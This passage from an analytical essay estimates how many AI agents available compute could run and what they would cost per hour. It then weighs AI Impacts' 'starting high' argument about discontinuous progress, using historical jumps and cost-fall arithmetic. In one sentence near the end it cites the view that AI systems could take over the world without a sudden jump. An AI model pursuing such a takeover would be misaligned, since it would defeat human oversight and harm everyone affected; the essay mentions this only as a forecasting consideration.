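4. Convert agents into full-time workers. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, compared with 40 for an employee, so each agent counts as 4.2 workers.

For the most capable models, the third step gives 33 million to 171 million agents, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Multiplying by 4.2 gives 139 million to 718 million full-time workers, which Li and Bye round to 140 million and 700 million. The United States has 342 million people, of whom an estimated 100 million are knowledge workers.

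With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open-weight model, the same chips would run about 1.9 billion agents, which could match the working hours of 8 billion people. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this as the upper bound. It is 11 to 58 times the estimate for the most capable models, entirely because each copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro uses less compute.

The first human-level system could instead lower the estimate. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power as today's most capable agents, the same chips would run 330,000 to 1.7 million copies. They would be equivalent to 1.4 million to 7.2 million full-time workers, only 1% to 7% of the number of American knowledge workers. The compute needed per copy is very uncertain. Epoch AI earlier discussed a figure of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone, but found that the number would be around 100,000 if each worker needed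 as much computation as a human brain, assumed to be 10¹⁵ operations a second.

For their headline numbers, Li and Bye also assume that every chip runs agents day and night. In a separate revenue estimate, they assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. At that share, the agents would work as many hours as 28 million to 144 million full-time workers, and only the upper part of that range exceeds the number of American knowledge workers. Slow data centre construction could also delay when the chips come into use.

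The estimate's main limitation is that it measures hours of work but not quality. Agents often work faster than people, but when Epoch AI tested six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks in November 2026, none met its standard for an employee. Hundreds of millions of such agents could do an enormous amount of work but still be unable to replace the same number of people.

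Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the computing power would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices. Dividing that revenue by a fifth of the agents' hours gives a price of $9 to $92 per agent-hour, depending on which ends of the revenue and hours ranges are paired. Today's best agents, running nonstop, would therefore cost about as much per hour as many people do.

Duane McMullen, a reader of Li and Bye's article, objected that current prices may not last. If the price of a fixed level of capability fell 13x, the same agents would bring in only $200 billion to $410 billion a year. Li and Bye accept that demand may not grow fast enough to prevent a glut of agents. Prices could then fall below the full cost of the service for a while, because companies that had already paid for their chips would gain from any price above the cost of power and other running expenses.

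### How soon others can run the same level

The number of copies also depends on who can run them. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI puts the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

A gap of 8 points seems to imply a lag of more than four months. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and at the rate of 14 points a year given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the best closed models would need about seven months to gain 8 points. The gap in points and the lag in months can disagree because scores rise in jumps. For example, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed that score. But Kimi's margin of error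 runs from 148 to 159, so the lag of any single model is a rough figure.

A lag of a few months is short compared with most of the waits for cost parity. If a human-level system started at 100 times the human cost and followed the slowing path above, its cost would have fallen only about fourfold after four months. An open-weight model released then at that price would still cost about 25 times as much as a worker. Many organisations could then obtain the system, but few would have reason to run many copies. They would also need suitable hardware, since a model like Kimi K2.6 is far too large for an ordinary computer.

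Closed models may remain the cheapest way to buy a given level of capability even after open models match it. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that this makes open models less of a threat to the leading companies than they seem. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, which matched o3's science score at low cost, is a closed model from the same company as o3.

Models that run on a single consumer graphics card take longer to catch up. In a review of its work from 2025, Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and MMLU. This still appeared to be true for science questions in 2026. The 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, released in April 2026, scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond in Google DeepMind's own tests. OpenAI's o3, released a year earlier, scored about 81%. At 4 bits per parameter,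 this version of Gemma 4 needs about 16 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a high-end consumer card, though the compression may lower its score.

One exam is weak evidence of how well a model can do real work, and the same model did far worse on difficult command-line tasks. A single card also runs far fewer sessions than a data centre rack. Many people would be able to run a copy or two on consumer hardware long before this added much to the total number of copies running.

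### Why spending can rise as prices fall

Whether cheaper AI leads to smaller bills depends on how strongly buyers respond to the price. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If ε is constant, then

total spending ∝ price^(1 − ε)

When the elasticity ε is greater than 1, spending rises as the price falls. With an elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold price cut would increase use 32-fold and spending about threefold. With an elasticity of 0.5, use would increase threefold and spending would fall by two-thirds.

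The elasticity of demand is unlikely to be constant for a system that can do a human job. Halving its cost from 100 times the wage to 50 times would attract few new employers, but halving it from 1.2 times the wage to 0.6 would make it cheaper than a person for everyone who employs people in that job. Demand could therefore jump once its cost falls below the wage.

Token use grew much faster than prices fell in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports data from OpenRouter, which routes requests to many companies' models. Between February and August, token use grew 14-fold among agents and 2.8-fold among people, or about 8.5-fold overall. Ramp's data show the average price per token falling 41% between March and September. A buyer whose use and prices followed these trends would have spent five times as much.

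That is only an illustration, because the two sets of customers differ and token counts are a poor guide to spending. More than 85% of the agents' tokens were earlier text that the models reread cheaply from a cache. OpenRouter is also only one platform, and it puts some traffic in a mixed category that could belong to either group.

Companies' own budgets show the rise in spending more directly. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x at OpenAI. These figures include training as well as inference, so they don't measure what customers spend on using the models.

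Newer models compete with older ones for the same chips. Suppose a chip earns $20 an hour running the newest model and $4 running last year's, and costs $3 an hour. Both uses are profitable, but a provider that is short of chips will choose the first. Last year's level may then be cheap to produce and still hard to buy at that cost. Older chips are in demand too. Amazon's cloud business increased one of its H100 prices from $5.19 to $5.97 an hour between August and October, according to Westenberg, in *Is Compute the New Oil?*

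Training also takes chips away from inference. In Epoch AI's trend data, the computation used to train leading models has grown 5x a year since 2020, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year. Developers have outpaced chip production partly because they started with a small share of the total. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Epoch AI expects the leading developers to take a much larger share within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on chip production.

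A newer model can usually do the older model's work, so chips switched to the newer model can still be used for that work. But if each copy of the newer model needs five times as much computation, the chips that ran a million copies of the older model can run only 200,000 of the newer one. An employer who needs only the older level of ability would then find fewer systems for hire, and pay more for each, than they would expect from the cost of running the older model.

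## Whether falling costs weaken or strengthen the starting-high argument

AI Impacts' "starting high" argument is that the first human-level AI would have a limited effect initially if it cost far more than a worker, because most employers would have no use for it until its price fell. But if the price then fell fast, the later effects would come in quick succession.

### The argument and the reasons for it

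The starting-high argument is that a measure with a large effect on society could start high, just as the first airplane's wingspan did. AI Impacts points out that the rarity of jumps in existing trends is only weak evidence about first steps. For example, the most joy anyone had ever got from a roller coaster jumped from zero to some positive amount with the first roller coaster.

AI Impacts gives three reasons why AGI might be especially likely to start high on a measure that matters. One is that AGI would be the first of an unusually new kind of thing, so it might bring the first progress on some measures. This was more convincing in 2018 than it is now, because companies have since sold several generations of general-purpose models, which can already do some paid work.

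Another reason is that a fully developed AGI would be far beyond anything available, so even the most basic working version might have a large effect. But AI Impacts knew of no general tendency for important technologies to begin with larger jumps. Of the jumps it had documented by then that equaled more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, it considered only nuclear weapons arguably very important. The others came from high-temperature superconductors, rocket cars and somewhat faster airplanes.

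The last reason is that there may be no version of AGI that works but works badly, just as half a word processor is useless. AI Impacts said that it did not understand the basis for this claim well enough to explain it. It also pointed out that humans are general intelligences that work but fall short of the ideal. Today's agents are further evidence against the claim, since they do a great deal of useful work despite falling short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

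### Broader measures of progress

AI Impacts mainly objects that any important new ability would also improve some broader measure that people were already tracking. For example, if AGI suddenly had a new trait that revolutionised the economy, the ability to turn resources into profit would jump too. People have been improving that ability for a very long time, and jumps in established trends are rare. On this view, that low base rate still applies to the starting-high argument, which was supposed to avoid it.

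AI Impacts later collected much more evidence on how often large jumps occur. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Ten events clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its past rate. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, wrote that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common.

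The jumps were concentrated in measures that matter less. The 16 trends for features of products, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years each. The six trends for how well products served their main purpose averaged 0.3. AI Impacts also looked at a few measures of value, which count costs as well as performance.

| Technology | Effect on performance | Effect on value for money |
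|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | About 7,000 years of progress in energy per unit of weight | No clear improvement over ordinary explosives |
| Whitney's cotton gin | 10 to 25 years of progress in cotton cleaned per person per day | Probably no large jump, possibly a moderate one |
| Penicillin for syphilis | No jump in deaths or cases | No clear jump, because treatment was already improving fast |
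| Printing press | No unusual jump in the number of books | A sharp fall in the price of books, but against an unclear trend |

None of the four made a clear large jump in value for money. This fits the objection, though the evidence is thin because the cost data are poor and in some cases AI Impacts could make only a rough judgment.

The steamship *Great Eastern* shows that a large jump in size need not bring a matching jump in value. It was built in the 19th century and weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which AI Impacts estimates put it roughly 400 years ahead of the trend. Grace notes that it apparently never filled its cargo holds and ran at a loss for years.

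### If the first system is expensive

A high running cost strengthens AI Impacts' objection. AI Impacts does not argue this itself, so the following case is a reconstruction from its premises.

Many broad economic measures depend on how much output a dollar buys. For a task that both a person and an AI system can do, the lowest available cost is

lowest cost = the smaller of the human cost and the AI cost

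Suppose a person charges $100 for a task, the first AI system able to do it costs $10,000, and the AI cost falls 10x a year.

| Years after the first system | AI cost | Lowest available cost | Tasks done for $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $100 | 1 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $100 | 1 |
| 2 | $100 | $100 | 1 |
| 3 | $10 | $10 | 10 |
| 4 | $1 | $1 | 100 |

The figure in the last column does not change when AI first reaches human-level ability. It rises two years later, through a series of price cuts. A system that cost $1 from the beginning would have raised the figure from 1 to 100 on its first day.

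Two of AI Impacts' other replies give reasons to expect an expensive start. One responds to the argument that crossing a threshold of ability could suddenly create a lot of value. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to make one. Bullet speed would jump, but the higher price would offset nearly all of the buyers' gain. Likewise, if human-level AI is very valuable, developers have reason to pay for huge amounts of computation per task to reach it early. AI Impacts describes this as a theoretical argument and does not know how well the evidence supports it.

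The other reply is that if using more hardware is a cheap way to make AI more capable, developers should already be using a lot of it by the time they reach any given capability level. AI Impacts would be surprised if they waited until the end to add it.

An expensive system would also be scarce, because each copy would use more of the available chips. Forethought cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a leading model can later run millions of copies of it. A hundredfold increase in computation per copy would cut the number of copies to tens of thousands. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* suggests that the most capable system might need many orders of magnitude more computation than weaker ones.

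A high initial price need not delay cheap AI. If costs fall 10x a year, a developer willing to spend 100 times a human's wage can demonstrate human-level ability two years before anyone could offer it at the human wage. The cheap system might arrive on the same date either way, but the expensive demonstration would give the world two years' notice.

### When a high price matters less

The comparison with wages does not apply to tasks that no person can do at any price. The first intercontinental ballistic missiles cut the minimum time for sending a military payload between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. No amount of spending on airplanes in 1957 could have achieved that speed. Similarly, if an AI system could find a medical treatment that people could not, buyers would compare its cost with the value of the treatment, and $5,000 an hour might be a low price. The broader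 measure, perhaps treatments found per dollar of research, could then jump suddenly. AI Impacts could still answer that such jumps are rare, but the system's high hourly cost would no longer be a reason to rule one out.

Some buyers also care more about gaining a capability than about its cost. The United States spent around $23 billion in 2018 dollars on the Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons. They transformed warfare even though they were not clearly a cheaper source of explosive power. This is a serious problem for the weakening case, because AI Impacts studied jumps partly because one party might gain a decisive advantage. A government or AI company seeking that advantage might pay far more than a wage.

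The benefit to the buyer depends on how many copies it can afford and how good they are. Anthropic's whole computing budget would pay for about 900 copies at $5,000 an hour each. That many extra office workers would make little difference to the world, but 900 copies of an outstanding AI researcher, working day and night, might speed up AI research considerably. Either kind of system could be called "human-level", since people's skills vary widely.

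Finally, the first system may be cheap for at least some jobs, since the known cases range from a small fraction of the human cost to 900 times as much. The weakening case then doesn't apply, because a cheap system improves output per dollar as soon as it is available. Only the number of chips and the speed of adoption would limit the gains.

### If the price falls quickly

The opposite case, also a reconstruction, is that organisations might have very little time to adapt once the expensive stage ends. While the system costs far more than a worker, few organisations use it, so few have reason to change how they hire, train or regulate. If its cost then falls tenfold a year, widespread use might follow soon after the first practical uses.

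Suppose a student starts a four-year degree when AI can already do the job it leads to, but at 1,000 times the wage. If the cost falls 10x a year, AI will cost a tenth of the wage by graduation, but if it falls 2x a year, AI will still cost more than 60 times the wage. A faster fall also shortens the time between AI matching the wage in one job and matching it in another. If the starting costs of two jobs, relative to their wages, differ by a factor of ten, AI will match the two wages one year apart at 10x a year, but more than three years apart at 2x.

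The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how steady progress can produce a sudden effect. Airplanes became faster year by year after 1903, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the ocean. When one did in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best passenger ship. AI Impacts estimates that the speed record for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of earlier progress, because years of improvement in airplane speed took effect on that route at once. Price could limit AI as range limited airplanes. AI could improve for years at a cost nobody would pay, and the improvements would all become useful when the cost fell below the human wage.

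### What the new copies would replace

AI Impacts' reply to the related "deployment scaling" argument counts against the strengthening case. The argument is that a developer that has built one AGI can quickly make a huge number of copies, causing a jump in the world's total intelligence. AI Impacts answers that almost all software is easy to copy. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but on each one it only replaces a slightly worse audio player. Copying can amplify an existing jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one.

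It answers the "Train vs. test" argument about spare computing power in much the same way. Spare computing power would cause a jump only if the first successful design were much better than usual, or already very powerful compared with other ways of doing the same work.

By the time human-level AI became cheap, employers would probably already be using cheap, somewhat less capable systems. Suppose a job costs $100,000 a year and consists of 100 equal tasks. An earlier AI system does 95 of them at a hundredth of the human cost, and a person does the other five, so the job now costs $5,950. If a new system does all 100 tasks at that lower cost, the job costs $1,000. The earlier system saved the employer $94,050 a year, and the new one saves another $4,950.

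But this calculation leaves out how much work the employer can get done. With the earlier system, each worker can cover 20 jobs, so a staff of 100 can do the work of 2,000, whereas the number of workers doesn't limit output with the new system. Employers may also be unable to divide a job so neatly. AI Impacts accepts that combining people with machines is inefficient and sometimes impossible. For example, a computer that reacts quickly but drives unsafely cannot make a human driver react faster. If employers could not use the earlier system for part of the job, they would get the whole $99,000 saving when the complete system became cheap.

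Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that somebody will build a slightly worse version of AGI before anyone builds AGI, because it is generally easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something. He also argues that a system a little short of extremely intelligent AI would already transform the world and produce growth almost as fast as the more intelligent system would. The earlier system might have the same ability at a higher price, or less ability at a low price. The second case matters more here, because people would use the cheap system and have time to adapt.

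Critics who expect a more sudden change reply that a small technical difference can separate a system with almost no effect from one with an enormous effect. For a single task, the human wage can be such a threshold, since demand for AI may jump once it costs less than a person. AI Impacts doubts that competition with people creates one threshold for the whole economy, because machines' advantage over people varies from task to task.

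The replacement argument also assumes that the public has access to the earlier systems. Forethought describes a training method, based on repeated distillation, in which the expensive version might never leave the laboratory. Google DeepMind used it for AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go:

1. Start with a model that can judge a position quickly but not very well.
2. Let it search through possible moves and replies, using the model thousands of times. This plays better but costs much more.
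3. Distil the results of that search into a new model.
4. Repeat the process with the new model.

If a company reached human-level AI this way, it could see the cost fall gradually while the public first saw the system as an affordable product. Outsiders would get no warning from the expensive stage unless the company disclosed it or a competitor released a slightly worse system first.

### A fast trend is not a discontinuity

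Even if cheap human-level AI arrived within two years of the first expensive system, AI Impacts might not count it as a discontinuity, because a rapid fall that continues an already rapid trend isn't a departure from it. If something is k times better than the trend predicted, then

years ahead of trend = ln k / ln(annual factor)

The improvement needed to jump even ten years ahead of a past trend depends greatly on how steep that trend was. Where costs have been falling 10x a year, a system ten times cheaper than expected is only one year ahead. In its 2018 review, AI Impacts treated jumps of more than about ten years as large, but in its later investigation it calls jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and only those of at least 100 years large.

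| Measure | Past annual factor | Improvement over trend that equals ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of AI at a fixed level | 10x | 10 billion-fold |
| Cost of DNA sequencing | 1.84x | About 445-fold |
| Cost of computing | 1.51x | About 62-fold |
| Output per dollar of labor (illustrative) | 1.02x | 1.22-fold |

A jump equal to ten years of progress is therefore almost impossible in the cost of AI, but an ordinary year of AI progress could cause one in a measure that had been improving more slowly. Suppose the lowest cost of doing a particular job had been improving by 2% a year while only people could do it. In the year after AI matched people at the job, the cost would fall tenfold, which equals about 116 years of progress at the old rate. This would be a large discontinuity if the cost were measured once a year. With monthly readings, the first month's fall would equal just under ten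 years of progress, and the later falls would look like a new, faster trend.

However, this jump is in the cost of one job, and AI Impacts' objection was about broader measures. If the job accounted for 1% of all pay, making it ten times cheaper would cut total labor costs by 0.9%, less than half a year's ordinary improvement. For the whole economy to jump ten years ahead, jobs that make up about a fifth of all pay would have to become ten times cheaper at once. Slow adoption and differences between jobs make that unlikely, even if AI prices fall very fast.

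The rate of progress can change greatly without registering as a jump, as land speed records show. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, the rate rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year. AI Impacts found no jump equal to more than ten years of progress when it compared each record with the average rate since the first, although it found four moderate jumps when it divided the history into separate trends. Such cases may be unusual, since Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking.

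The speed of a change may matter more to society than whether it meets this definition. Grace thinks AI systems or a small group of people could take over the world without a sudden jump in anything, although she considers that less likely. The student in the earlier example has the same four years to adapt whether or not the price follows its old trend.

### When each case holds

The effect of falling costs depends on what the system is compared with. A system that starts at 100 times the wage has less effect on arrival than one that is cheap from the start, even if it soon becomes cheap. But if its price falls quickly, it has much more effect than a system that stays expensive. A high first price therefore weakens the starting-high argument, but for less time if the price falls quickly.

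The weakening case holds if the first system costs well above a wage, is used mainly for work people can already do, and doesn't give any buyer a decisive advantage from a few copies. It is stronger if developers release the system while it is still expensive, because others can then study it and prepare. It fails for jobs where AI is cheap as soon as it is good enough to do them.

Falling costs strengthen the starting-high argument if prices fall faster than institutions can respond, AI reaches human parity in many jobs at about the same time, and the new system is much more capable than the cheap ones already in use. If employers have already given most of a job to weaker AI, a cheap human-level system saves them little more. If they have not, because the remaining tasks were too hard to separate or because rules required a person to do the whole job, much of the change could come within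 a year or two of parity.
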